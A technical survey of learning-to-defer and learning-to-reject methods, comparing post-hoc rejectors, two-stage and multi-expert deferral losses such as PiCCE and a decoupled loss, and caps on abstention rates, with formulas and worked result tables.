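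The error bound for rejector training has two parts. The first part measures how poor the rejector is, and it shrinks to zero as the deferral score approaches the best score for the frozen classifier. The second measures how weak the classifier is, as the difference between its error rate and the lowest possible error rate. If the classifier makes three more errors per 100 inputs than the ideal one, the bound guarantees only that a perfect rejector will bring the system within 0.03 of the best loss.

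### Results when few inputs should be deferred

Narasimhan and colleagues first tested both methods on synthetic data with two groups of points. In one group, no straight line can separate the classes. The classifier was linear, and the expert used quadratic features but was trained on only one group. Over 250 trials with deferral fees from 0 to 0.5, rejector training matched or beat the extra-class and one-versus-all losses at most deferral rates. Threshold correction did worse than rejector training because a linear model can't estimate the class probabilities well.

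On photographs, the order of the two post-hoc methods reversed, and threshold correction did slightly better. The classifier was a small network trained on all classes, and the expert was a larger network trained on only some of them: five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, 50 of the 100 in CIFAR-100, and the dog breeds in ImageNet. Both methods were more accurate than the older joint losses at most deferral rates. Chow's rule did badly when it deferred many images, because it doesn't account for the expert's errors and sent the expert images from classes the expert hadn't been trained on.

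The gains were largest when the system deferred only a few images, as it should when the fee is high. At these low deferral rates, systems trained with the joint losses performed worse than the small network alone, so a designer who raised the fee to reduce deferral would have done better with no expert. Most of the post-hoc advantage here probably comes from preserving the classifier, since it answers nearly everything when few images are deferred.

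They also tested adaptive inference, in which a system saves computation by sending only some inputs to a larger model. This time the larger model had trained on every class. The joint losses again did badly when the system could use little computation. The post-hoc methods did much better, but only matched or slightly beat Chow's rule, which needs no training beyond the classifier's own.

Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods depend on a reliable first-stage classifier. Its errors carry over to the final system, and second-stage errors can add to them. They therefore suggest looking for a joint loss that doesn't underfit, and name a hinge loss whose scores must sum to zero as a candidate.

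### When a confidence threshold is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues explained why Chow's rule did so well with a generalist expert. A confidence threshold is optimal at every deferral rate if the smaller model's confidence puts the inputs in the same order as the benefit of deferring them. A larger model that is equally accurate on every input meets this condition.

The two orders differ if some training labels are random. Both models are then no better than chance on the affected inputs. The smaller model has low confidence on these inputs, so the system defers them, and each deferral incurs the fee without improving accuracy.

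Jitkrittum and colleagues trained small networks that take the smaller model's class probabilities and predict the benefit of deferring. In one version, the training target was 1 if only the larger model was right, −1 if only the smaller one was, and 0 otherwise. They tested these rejectors on ImageNet with a dog specialist as the larger model, on CIFAR-100 with random labels in 10 or 25 classes, and on CIFAR-100 with few training examples for many classes. The rejectors beat confidence thresholds in all three settings. With the dog specialist, the gains were largest at low deferral rates. With random labels, the rejectors learned not to defer images on which the smaller model had extremely low confidence, whereas Chow's rule would defer them.

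Learned rejectors can also overfit. When the dog specialist was trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its advantage became harder to predict, and the rejector trained on differences in correctness did well on its training data but poorly on new images. It overfit even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. If the larger model's errors are unpredictable, a learned rejector cannot improve on a confidence threshold.

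### Rejecting a language model's outputs

For some tasks, training the predictor and rejector together isn't practical. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2024) studies decontextualisation, which means rewriting a sentence from a passage so that it makes sense on its own. A sentence can have many acceptable rewrites, but the training data usually contain only one, so joint training would require someone to judge every new output as the model changed. With a fixed model, people need to judge each output only once.

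The authors labelled 2,000 rewrites by a fixed language model, MT5 XXL, and found 89% acceptable. They then trained a second language model as the rejector. Let $a$ be 1 for an acceptable output and −1 for an unacceptable one, and let the system use the output when $r>0$. The loss is

$$
L=e^{\frac{\alpha}{2}(r-a)}+c\,e^{-\beta r}.
$$

This adapts the approach of Cortes and colleagues, and fixing the predictor removes the difficulty that their approach had with many classes. The rejector no longer needs to consider how probability is divided among the wrong answers, only whether the given answer is right. One setting of the constants therefore puts the boundary in the correct place for every input:

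$$
\frac{2\beta c}{\alpha}=c\,e^{\alpha/2}+(1-c)\,e^{-\alpha/2}.
$$

At $c=0.07$ and $\alpha=4$, the value they used for $\alpha$, this gives $\beta\approx18.4$. With $\beta=10$, the ideal rejector for this loss would reject any output with more than a 3% chance of error, although rejection is worthwhile only above 7%. With the correct constants and unrestricted functions, the excess system loss is at most a constant times the square root of the excess surrogate loss.

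The table gives the results at five rejection costs. The system loss follows from the published precision and coverage.

| Rejection cost | Errors among accepted outputs | Outputs rejected | System loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 0.065 |
| 0.07 | 5.5% | 9.4% | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 5.1% | 11.9% | 0.051 |
| 0.04 | 4.7% | 13.7% | 0.046 |
| 0.03 | 3.1% | 37.9% | 0.031 |

At $c=0.07$, the rejector roughly halves the loss of 0.11 that accepting every output would give. A rejector trained with cross-entropy, with its threshold set to give the same 5.1% error rate among accepted outputs, rejected about 36% of outputs instead of 12%. Its extra rejections prevented only 0.05 errors each on average, so they would be over-deferral at any rejection cost noticeably above 0.05.

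Judged by system loss, the rejectors trained by Mohri and colleagues accept too many outputs, although their coverage, which the paper emphasises, is close to the theoretical limit. At rejection costs of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, rejecting every output would have been at least as good. At $c=0.07$, the rejector trained for $c=0.03$ would have had a loss of 0.046, compared with 0.056 for the one trained for $c=0.07$. A likely reason is that each rejector learned from only 1,500 examples, about 165 of them unacceptable.

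### Two-stage losses

Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), also started from a classifier that someone had already trained. They treat "use the classifier" and "defer" as two competing options. With a single expert, the loss for the second stage is

$$
L=-\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]\log\frac{e^{M}}{e^{M}+e^{g}}-(1-k)\log\frac{e^{g}}{e^{M}+e^{g}},
$$

where $M$ is the classifier's highest score, now fixed, $g$ is the deferral score and $k$ is the full cost of deferring the example. The best deferral score exceeds $M$ when the expert's accuracy minus the fee exceeds the classifier's accuracy.

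Mao and colleagues write that the method of Narasimhan and colleagues can't be applied to a classifier trained in the standard way. This is true of the full procedure that Narasimhan and colleagues tested, since its first stage uses a deferral loss. But the procedure's rejector loss gives the correct decision for any fixed classifier, so the two approaches differ less than Mao and colleagues suggest.

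The losses differ in how clearly they separate the options. Rejector training weights each option by its cost, while the two-stage loss weights it by its accuracy, less any fee. For the easiest X-ray image, the ideal probability of deferral is 0.19 under rejector training but 0.47 under the two-stage loss, because the two-stage weights, 0.87 and 0.97, are much closer in proportion than the rejector-training weights, 0.13 and 0.03. The two-stage loss therefore has the same near-tie on easy inputs as the extra-class loss, though the near-tie can no longer harm the classifier. On inputs that both the classifier and the expert usually get wrong, the two-stage loss separates the options more clearly than rejector training does.

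Mao and colleagues proved that the excess system loss shrinks to zero as both stages approach their best surrogate losses. They also proved realizable consistency, but only for a constant deferral cost. If this cost is positive, a system has zero loss only if it never defers and its classifier is always right, so the result is of little use when the classifier is too small for its task.

In their experiments, a very small network could defer to one larger network. On CIFAR-10, the small network alone was 70.6% accurate, and the system was 72.6% accurate with no fee and 71.7% with a fee of 0.3. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 91.9% with no fee and to 91.7% with a fee of 0.1. They did not report deferral rates, but by the break-even test, deferral at these fees reduced the system loss only if the system deferred less than about 4% of images on CIFAR-10 and 5% on SVHN.

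### Comparing where each model does well

In May 2026, Alexander Soen and colleagues proposed another way to train a rejector for a fixed classifier, in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. They imagine two reweighted versions of the data, one favouring examples on which the classifier does well and the other favouring examples on which the expert does well, with neither moving too far from the original distribution. The system defers an input that is sufficiently more typical of the expert's reweighted data than of the classifier's.

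A network can learn this comparison as a two-class problem. Each training example appears once for the classifier and once for the expert, with a weight of $e^{-\ell/\gamma}$, where $\ell$ is the loss of the model in question and $\gamma$ is a temperature that controls how strongly errors reduce the weight. If $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, then at $\gamma=0.5$ a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one 0.135. The network learns the ratio

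$$
\rho(x)=\frac{p+0.135(1-p)}{q+0.135(1-q)},
$$

where $p$ and $q$ are here the classifier's and the expert's chances of being right. The system defers when the ratio is below a threshold. One network can serve every deferral rate, because the designer can move the threshold without retraining.

Without a fee, a threshold of 1 gives the correct rule. With a fee, the ratio can rank inputs in the wrong order. If the classifier is right 85% of the time and the expert 92%, the ratio is 0.93 and deferring prevents 0.07 errors on average. If they are right 10% and 15% of the time, the ratio is 0.84 and deferring prevents 0.05. At a fee of 0.06, only the first deferral is worthwhile, but any threshold that defers the first input also defers the second. Soen and colleagues proved that using different temperatures for the classifier and the expert can remove this error. In the example, raising the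 classifier's temperature to about 0.58 would correct the order. But the right temperature depends on the fee, and changing the temperature requires retraining.

The main experiments used equal temperatures and were run on CIFAR-100 and two medical image datasets, PathMNIST (tissue samples) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions). On clean data, all the methods performed about equally. With random labels, scarce classes or a specialist expert, the density-ratio method usually had the best or second-best accuracy at a given deferral rate. The rejector trained on differences in correctness came closest to it and sometimes did better, but failed badly on PathMNIST with a specialist, perhaps because of overfitting.

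At low deferral rates, the new method has no clear advantage. On PathMNIST, an exponential version of the two-stage loss did well when the system deferred fewer than about 30% of images, and fell clearly behind only at higher rates. These comparisons measure how well each method chooses which inputs to defer, not whether it would defer the right number at a given fee.

### A joint loss that keeps the fee separate

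In October 2026, Shirley Liu, Florence Regol and colleagues returned to joint training in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, with the kind of hinge loss that Narasimhan and colleagues had suggested. Their system trains several classifiers of increasing cost together with a router that chooses among them. For a classifier with scores $v_1,\dots,v_K$ that sum to zero and a cost of $c$, the loss is

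$$
\ell=\sum_{j\neq y}\max\Big(0,\;v_j+\frac{1}{K-1}\Big)+\frac{K}{K-1}\,c .
$$

The total loss averages this over the classifiers, weighted by the router's probabilities. The ideal score is 1 for the likeliest class and $-1/(K-1)$ for every other class. With these scores, the loss is exactly $K/(K-1)$ times the error plus the cost. Because the cost is a separate term that puts no weight on wrong classes, it can't flatten the labels. With 100 classes, the likeliest class scores 1.01 higher than each of the others, whatever the cost.

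Liu, Regol and colleagues proved that the excess system loss is at most a constant times the excess surrogate loss, without the square root that appears in the bounds for cross-entropy. For $T$ classifiers and $K$ classes, the constant is $T(K-1)$ if the router sends each input straight to one classifier, and $2^{T-1}(K-1)$ if inputs pass through the classifiers in sequence. With two classifiers and 100 classes, both constants are 198, so the guarantee is useful only when training brings the surrogate loss very close to its minimum. The weighting also brings back a risk of joint training, since a classifier learns little from inputs that the router sends elsewhere.

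They tested the loss with small classifiers that took the answers of fixed language models as input. In one test, a sequence of Llama models with 1, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered multiple-choice school mathematics questions. As the costs of the two larger models rose from 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.1 and 0.2, the share of questions deferred past the smallest model fell from 66% to 36%, and the share that reached the largest fell from about 60% to 10%.

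The system therefore responds to cost, but at the highest costs it probably defers too little. The smallest model was about as accurate on the questions it kept as on all questions, so the router wasn't selecting the easier ones for it. In a related test with direct routing, that model was right on about 49% of all questions. If its accuracy was similar here, passing a question to the middle model, which was right at least 90% of the time, would have prevented about 0.4 errors on average, at a cost of 0.1.

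Another test used three Qwen language models and questions about everyday knowledge. Two earlier methods, FrugalGPT and TREACLE, keep the classifiers fixed and train only the routing.

| Method | Wrong answers | Average cost | System loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, hinge loss | 16.3% | 0.034 | 0.197 |
| Joint training, cross-entropy | 18.7% | 0.033 | 0.220 |
| TREACLE | 19.5% | 0.033 | 0.228 |
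| FrugalGPT | 22.0% | 0.035 | 0.255 |

The average costs are nearly equal, so the hinge loss did better because the system made fewer errors, not because it used the expensive models less. The evidence is also weak. All four published error rates are whole multiples of 1/123, which suggests a test set of 123 questions. In that case, the hinge loss led to three fewer errors than cross-entropy and four fewer than TREACLE.

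Liu, Regol and colleagues found that the router needs more labelled data than the classifiers do, so they also correct it after training. They group similar inputs, label a large unlabelled set with the strongest classifier, and use a small labelled set to adjust for that classifier's errors. The system changes a routing decision only when a confidence interval indicates that the alternative is no worse. On synthetic data with 2,000 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled examples, the correction fixed 10.65% of routing decisions and introduced errors in 1.45%. With only 100 labelled examples for training and another 100 for the correction, the classifiers were so poor that even the best router for them differed from the ideal one on about a fifth of inputs.

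## Several experts: why adding experts can raise deferral and error together

Adding an expert cannot make an ideal system worse. Let $q_j(x)$ be the probability that expert $j$ is right on input $x$. If the experts are free, the system should compare the highest class probability with the highest $q_j(x)$ and choose the option with the higher probability. Adding an expert cannot lower the highest $q_j(x)$. The same holds with fees, since one more option cannot raise the lowest expected cost. Trained systems often behave differently. In several experiments, adding experts made the system defer more inputs and get more answers wrong, even though consulting them was free.

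### How each correct expert adds weight to deferral

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the extra-class design to several experts. With $K$ classes and $J$ experts, the network has $K+J$ outputs, and the system defers to expert $j$ when output $K+j$ has the highest score. If $m_j$ is the answer of expert $j$, the cross-entropy version of the loss is

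$$
L=-\log s_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\log s_{K+j}.
$$

The true class has a weight of 1, and each correct expert adds a weight of 1 to a deferral output. If six of eight experts are correct, the deferral outputs together have six times the weight of the true class.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, derived this form from the system loss. A deferral output is never the true class, so they count every deferral as an error and then correct for that. If $k_j$ is the full cost of deferring to expert $j$, the system loss is

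$$
\mathbf{1}[\text{output}\neq y]-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-k_j)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{output}=K+j].
$$

For a deferral to expert $j$, this gives $1-(1-k_j)=k_j$, as it should. Apart from a constant, the formula is a weighted sum of classification errors, one for the true class and one for each expert. Replacing each error with cross-entropy gives a surrogate in which expert $j$ has weight $1-k_j$. Without fees, this weight is 1 if the expert is right and 0 if the expert is wrong. The surrogate is Bayes-consistent for any number of experts.

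The trouble is in the size of the weights. Averaged over the possible classes and answers, the outputs that the network should learn are

$$
\text{class } y:\ \frac{\eta_y}{1+A},\qquad \text{expert } j:\ \frac{q_j}{1+A},\qquad A=\sum_{j=1}^{J}q_j .
$$

With eight experts who are each right 80% of the time, $A$ is 6.4, so the loss divides every class probability by 7.4. With one such expert, it divides them by 1.8. The table shows the targets for an input whose two possible classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

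| Output | One expert | Eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelier class | 0.500 | 0.122 |
| Other class | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Each expert | 0.444 | 0.108 |
| All experts together | 0.444 | 0.865 |

The system should answer in both cases, but the right decision leads by only 0.014 with eight experts, compared with 0.056 with one. If the network overestimates one expert's output by 0.02, the system with eight experts defers by mistake, while the system with one expert still answers. A deferral fee also flattens the targets, but this example has no fee, and the 2024 correction for fees has no smoothing term to act on.

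The same error also spreads to the other experts, a weakness of the softmax loss that Verma and colleagues identified. An expert's estimated accuracy is its output divided by the total probability of all the classes, which is only 0.135 with eight experts. If 0.02 of this shifts to one expert's output, the estimated accuracy of each of the other seven rises from 80% to 94%.

As with a fee, flattening is harmful only if the network's errors don't shrink along with the gaps. The difference between the raw scores of the likelier class and an expert is $\ln(0.9/0.8)$, about 0.12, however many experts there are. But with eight experts, the class score has to exceed eight expert scores instead of one. Suppose the class score is exact and each expert's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The system then defers by mistake 12% of the time with one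 expert and 64% of the time with eight. Any method that compares a class score with the highest of several noisy estimates has this problem, even if its targets are not flattened.

### PiCCE: one correct expert per example

In *When More Experts Hurt* (February 2026), Liu and colleagues traced the weakening of the classifier to the sum $A$ and proposed a loss called PiCCE ("Pick the Confident and Correct Expert"). If the designer knew the best expert for each input, the loss would need a deferral term only for that expert. The best expert is unknown during training, so an obvious substitute is the expert with the highest current score. The loss would then reward that expert only if it was right.

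That version is discontinuous. Suppose two experts each have an output of 0.3 and only the first is right. The deferral term is $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20, if the first expert is slightly ahead, and zero if the second is. An arbitrarily small change in the scores can therefore make the loss jump by 1.20, and the gradient that training follows does not reflect this jump.

The jump is also in the wrong direction, since the loss is lower with the mistaken expert in front. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time on an input and another 60%. Apart from a term that depends only on the class probabilities, the lowest expected loss is 1.31 with the better expert in front and 1.06 with the worse one, so exact minimisation would choose the worse expert.

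PiCCE instead picks the highest-scoring expert among those who got the example right:

$$
L=-\log s_y-\max_{j:\,m_j=y}\log s_{K+j}.
$$

If no expert is right, there is no second term. In the example with two outputs of 0.3, the first expert is the only candidate, so it doesn't matter which of the two outputs is higher. Two correct experts have equal scores at the moment they swap ranks, so the loss doesn't jump then either.

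Each example now has a total weight of at most 2, and the loss divides the class probabilities by

$$
1+\Pr(\text{at least one expert is right}\mid x)\;\le\;2 .
$$

With eight independent experts who are each right 80% of the time, the divisor is just under 2 instead of 7.4. The target for the likelier class rises from 0.122 to 0.45, and its lead over the top expert's target rises from 0.014 to 0.05.

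### What the consistency proof needs

Liu and colleagues proved that PiCCE is Bayes-consistent if, on every input, a single expert is the most accurate and adds the most to any group of the others. Adding that expert to any group without them must raise the probability that at least one member is right by more than adding any other expert outside the group would.

Two equally accurate experts fail this condition because neither is the single best, but the system's decisions are still correct. If the two are exact copies and are right on the same 80% of cases, the loss is lowest when either copy's output is 0.44 and the other's is zero. The system still defers only when the top class probability is below 0.8. If the two make independent mistakes, the best outputs are 0.41 and 0.08, and the rule is again correct. As the paper points out, the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

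Other violations do cause errors. Suppose an X-ray shows one of three diseases, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. One radiologist always names the first disease and another always names the second. A third has the patient's records and is right three quarters of the time when the disease is one of those two, but never recognises the third disease. The third radiologist is right 60% of the time overall, so the system should defer to them. Under PiCCE, the expert part of the expected loss is 1.24 when the third radiologist has the largest output, but 1.20 when the first two share the deferral weight and the third's output is zero. Minimising the PiCCE loss therefore favours a system that is right 40% of the time, even with unlimited data. The original multi-expert loss would choose the third radiologist here, so this error is a drawback of PiCCE's smaller divisor.

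### Error and coverage with more experts

Liu and colleagues tested the cross-entropy (CE) and one-versus-all (OvA) losses with and without PiCCE, with no fee for consulting an expert. MiceBone contains microscope images of collagen fibres in three classes, and its experts are eight professional annotators. Chaoyang contains images of colon tissue in four classes, and its experts are two pathologists who are 87% and 91% accurate. To test larger numbers of experts, the researchers added simulated ones with the same settings. The ImageNet experts were also simulated. Each was right 88% of the time on its own five dog breeds and 75% of the time on other breeds, and guessed on everything else. The table gives system error and coverage as percentages averaged over three runs.

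| Dataset and experts | CE | OvA | PiCCE-CE | PiCCE-OvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone, 2 | 15.17, 60.92 | 14.91, 72.26 | 15.23, 69.28 | 14.06, 83.34 |
| MiceBone, 8 | 16.72, 43.62 | 16.72, 57.62 | 13.35, 60.72 | 13.03, 59.96 |
| Chaoyang, 2 | 1.32, 53.86 | 1.51, 32.33 | 1.22, 63.05 | 1.46, 37.76 |
| Chaoyang, 8 | 3.35, 41.23 | 2.48, 13.17 | 2.04, 50.90 | 1.02, 20.38 |
| ImageNet, 4 | 42.74, 89.08 | 45.77, 88.45 | 42.10, 89.85 | 42.41, 89.17 |
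| ImageNet, 20 | 48.00, 88.51 | 66.56, 83.90 | 41.32, 90.01 | 42.25, 89.08 |

The problem is clearest on MiceBone. Going from two experts to eight, the CE system deferred 17 more images and made 1.6 more errors per 100 images, so the larger group was worse even with no deferral fee. With eight experts, PiCCE-CE deferred 17 fewer images and made 3.4 fewer errors per 100 than CE. With two experts, there was little to fix. PiCCE-CE deferred eight fewer images per 100 but had a slightly higher error, by about one image in the test set of 1,543, so it would have the lower system loss at any fee above 0.007.

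PiCCE systems also deferred more as experts were added. This can be right, because a better group of experts is worth consulting more often. On MiceBone, PiCCE-CE deferred nine more images per 100 with eight experts than with two, and each additional deferral prevented 0.22 errors on average. For PiCCE-OvA, each additional deferral prevented only 0.044 errors, so if each deferral counted as 0.05 errors, the system with two experts would have been better.

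On Chaoyang, PiCCE-CE reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With eight experts instead of two, it deferred 12 more images per 100, and its error rose from 1.22% to 2.04%. The consistency proof assumes a single best expert, and there probably wasn't one here because the simulated pathologists were as accurate as the real ones. Flattening can't be the whole cause, because PiCCE's divisor never exceeds 2.

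On ImageNet, most of the harm came from the classifier. When the number of experts grew from four to 20, the CE system's error rose by more than five points, while its deferral rate rose only from 10.9% to 11.5%. Measured alone, the classifiers also became less accurate as experts were added. The OvA system had a less accurate classifier and also deferred too often. With 20 experts, it deferred 16.1% of images although dogs make up only 12% of the classes, so at least four images in every 100 went to an expert who could only guess.

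The researchers also gave the dog experts overlapping specialities, so that every breed had an expert who was 88% accurate on it, however many experts there were. An ideal system would therefore have the same error with four experts as with 20, but CE's error rose from 41.56% to 46.37% and PiCCE-CE's from 41.23% to 42.07%. Deferral doesn't always rise with error. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, CE's error rose from 16.10% to 19.22% while it deferred five fewer images per 100. The published averages don't include a measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

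### Does a shared set of scores always cause trouble?

In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (April 2026), Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues argued that such repairs only replace one failure with another. They blame treating classes and experts as competing options with one shared set of scores. Class probabilities must add up to 1, but several experts can be right at once, so the two kinds of quantity don't belong on one scale. They examined five losses in detail.

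The original cross-entropy loss distorts the targets and also weights examples unequally. An example that six of eight experts get right has a total weight of 7, while one they all get wrong has a weight of 1. Training therefore concentrates on inputs that many experts get right, although the system most needs its own classifier where they fail.

PiCCE limits the weight but suppresses correct experts. If two experts are right and their scores are 0.30 and 0.20, the slope of the loss is −0.40 for the higher score and +0.40 for the lower one, so gradient descent raises the higher score and lowers the other. An expert with a small early lead can therefore stay ahead permanently.

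To test this, Montreuil and colleagues built a problem with a generalist and a specialist. On 15% of inputs, the specialist is right 75% of the time, and the generalist and the best possible classifier are each right 60% of the time. The system should defer exactly these inputs to the specialist. PiCCE instead deferred 18% of all inputs, always to the generalist. Its system loss exceeded the optimum by 0.035, compared with 0.003 for Montreuil and colleagues' own loss.

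Liu and colleagues' condition holds in this problem, so the exact minimum of PiCCE puts the specialist first. The expert part of the expected loss is 0.84 there, compared with 1.10 at a local minimum that puts the generalist first. Swapping the two experts would lower the loss from 1.10, but every small step away from that local minimum raises it. The generalist is more accurate than the specialist on the other 85% of inputs, which probably puts it first early in training. PiCCE's consistency doesn't help here because training stops at the local minimum.

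The remaining three losses have weaknesses of other kinds:

- ASM, the asymmetric softmax, has the right targets, but errors in the experts' estimated accuracies leak into the training of the class scores. In one worked example, the ordinary slope for the true class is −0.75 and the leak adds −0.32. The leak can grow with the number of experts.
- With OvA, whose class probabilities need not add up to 1, three classes can have estimates of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69 at once. If the best expert has 0.70, the system answers, although no real set of probabilities would give three classes more than one half each.
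- The multi-expert loss with realizable consistency and mean absolute error doesn't rank the experts who are right and, like other losses of that kind, learns slowly. It deferred every input in all three of their tests on image and forest data.

These proofs concern five losses, so they don't show that every loss with shared scores must fail. The case against OvA is the weakest. Its scores don't compete in training, and in the specialist problem both OvA and ASM did as well as the loss that Montreuil and colleagues proposed.

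### The decoupled loss

Their alternative estimates the class probabilities with a softmax over the classes alone, giving $p_y$, and each expert's accuracy with a separate logistic output, $u_j$:

$$
L=-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\log u_j+\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]\log(1-u_j)\Big).
$$

The system answers if the highest $p_y$ is at least as large as the highest $u_j$, and otherwise defers to the expert with the highest $u_j$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight training gives to the expert scores. For any positive $\lambda$, the loss is lowest when every $p_y$ equals $\eta_y$ and every $u_j$ equals $q_j$. Training raises the score of every correct expert, and copying an expert changes neither the class targets nor the estimates for the other experts.

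The decoupled loss is less of a break with earlier work than the paper suggests. With one expert and $\lambda=1$, it is exactly the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues trained in 2022 before applying threshold correction. As with that correction, a designer can subtract each expert's fee from $u_j$ after training, without flattening anything. The decoupled loss also shares the earlier method's main drawback, which is that a small classifier doesn't specialise in the inputs that the experts get wrong.

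Montreuil and colleagues proved that if the surrogate is within $t$ of its minimum, the system loss exceeds its optimum by at most

$$
\max\Big\{2\sqrt2,\ \sqrt{2J/\lambda}\Big\}\,\sqrt{t}.
$$

If the weight per expert, $\lambda/J$, is at least one quarter, the constant is 2.83 for any number of experts $J$. For the original cross-entropy loss, Mao and colleagues proved a bound with the constant $\sqrt2\,(J+1)$, which is 12.7 with eight experts. Montreuil and colleagues quote a smaller constant for the same loss, $\sqrt{2(J+1)}$, which is 4.2 with eight experts but still grows with $J$.

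Even when the constant is fixed, adding experts can weaken the guarantee, because $t$ contains a term for each expert. Suppose the classifier and every expert estimate each have an excess of 0.001 and the weight per expert is one half. With eight experts, $t$ is 0.005 and the system loss is within 0.20 of the optimum. With 32 experts, $t$ is 0.017 and the guarantee is only that the loss is within 0.37.

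### The decoupled loss against PiCCE

In a synthetic problem with 24 overlapping experts, the best decision was always either to answer or to defer to the same top expert. The decoupled system came within 0.0002 of the lowest possible system loss. PiCCE was 0.238 above that minimum, and the system trained with the original cross-entropy loss was 0.348 above it. The table gives results on less artificial data. Each cell shows, as percentages, the system's accuracy, its classifier's accuracy if it answered everything, and the coverage.

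| Dataset and experts | Original CE | PiCCE-CE | Decoupled | Classifier trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 81.5, 90.2, 53 | 85.8, 88.8, 62 | 91.8, 90.9, 96 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 | 71.2, 87.2, 31 | 85.9, 88.0, 64 | 91.9, 90.8, 96 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10H, 20 | 95.1, 74.2, 18 | 95.3, 89.0, 40 | 96.1, 88.9, 53 | 88.8 |
| Covertype, 5 | 89.9, 90.7, 10 | 90.8, 91.1, 45 | 93.4, 94.1, 71 | 92.9 |

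In the CIFAR-10 test, no simulated expert was right more than 70% of the time, so there was little reason to defer. With 32 experts, the system trained with the original loss deferred 69% of images and was 16 points less accurate than if it had answered them all itself. PiCCE deferred more than a third of images and lost two to three points by deferring. The decoupled system deferred about 4% and gained a point. The researchers measured these accuracies on the same validation images they used to choose among versions of each model, so the figures are a little optimistic, but that can hardly explain the six-point gap between the decoupled loss and PiCCE.

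PiCCE did no worse with 32 experts than with eight, as expected given its bounded divisor. Its excess deferral probably has another cause, which is that the class and expert scores are nearly tied on easy inputs. Separate outputs avoid this near-tie. If an image's class is certain and the best expert is right 70% of the time, the ideal class score under PiCCE is only 0.36 above the expert's.

On CIFAR-10H, which adds human labels to CIFAR-10 images, the decoupled system made 13 fewer deferrals and 0.8 fewer errors per 100 images than PiCCE. Most of the expert answers were probably artificial, because each annotator typically labelled about 200 of the 10,000 images and the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically.

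The task in Covertype is to predict the type of forest on a piece of land. The five experts were other trained models, the best of them about 85% accurate. The decoupled system again had the highest accuracy, 93.4%, and was the only one to beat a classifier trained alone. But its own classifier would have been 94.1% accurate without any deferral. Sending 29% of inputs to the experts lowered the system's accuracy by 0.7 points, which is over-deferral even if the experts are free.

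A likely reason is that the experts had learned from the same training data that the system used to judge them. Models such as random forests, one of the five, can be far more accurate on examples they have seen than on new ones. The system would then overestimate the experts' accuracy. Separating the scores does not correct this, but estimating accuracy on examples kept out of the experts' training would.

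## Capping the rejection rate, and rejecting only when rejection is clearly optimal

When a trained system defers far too often, as several did in the multi-expert tests, a blunt remedy is to limit how many inputs it may reject. A limit also suits organisations that can't assign a penalty to each rejection. A clinic may know that its radiologists have time for 40 extra images a day without knowing how to weigh a reading against a missed diagnosis. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this situation, in which the bottleneck is the capacity to process rejected inputs, and notes that Chow's 1957 paper already covered a limit on rejections as well as a penalty for them.

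### Two kinds of cap

The designer can cap either rejections or errors. Let $e(x)$ be the predictor's chance of being wrong on input $x$, and let $a(x)$ be 1 if the system accepts the input and 0 if it rejects it. The selective error is the error rate among accepted inputs. With a minimum coverage of $\omega$, which caps rejections at $1-\omega$, the problem is

$$
\min\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[e(x)\,a(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[a(x)]}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[a(x)]\ge\omega .
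$$

With a maximum selective error of $\lambda$, it is

$$
\max\ \mathbb{E}[a(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\mathbb{E}[e(x)\,a(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[a(x)]}\le\lambda .
$$

Bounded abstention caps the rejection rate, and bounded improvement caps the error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applications. The bank can cap rejections if it has a fixed number of loan officers, or cap errors if it can tolerate only so many mistakes and then find out how many officers it needs.

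A Lagrange multiplier turns the cap on rejections into a price. At a coverage of exactly $\omega$, minimising the selective error is the same as minimising accepted errors as a share of all inputs. Adding a charge of $\mu$ for each rejection beyond the allowance gives

$$
\mathbb{E}[e(x)\,a(x)]+\mu\big(\mathbb{E}[1-a(x)]-(1-\omega)\big).
$$

Accepting an input adds $e(x)$ to this total and rejecting it adds $\mu$. The best system therefore rejects when $e(x)>\mu$, which is Chow's rule with $\mu$ as the rejection cost. The right $\mu$ makes the system reject a share $1-\omega$ of inputs.

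The cap on errors also implies a price, but a higher one than it might seem. It requires the sum of $e(x)-\lambda$ over accepted inputs to be at most zero. With a multiplier $\nu$, accepting an input is worth $1-\nu(e(x)-\lambda)$, so the system accepts when

$$
e(x)<\lambda+\frac1\nu .
$$

A designer who wants a selective error of 5% and rejects every input with more than a 5% chance of error will reject too many. Selective error is an average over the accepted inputs, so those with less than a 5% chance of error can offset some with more.

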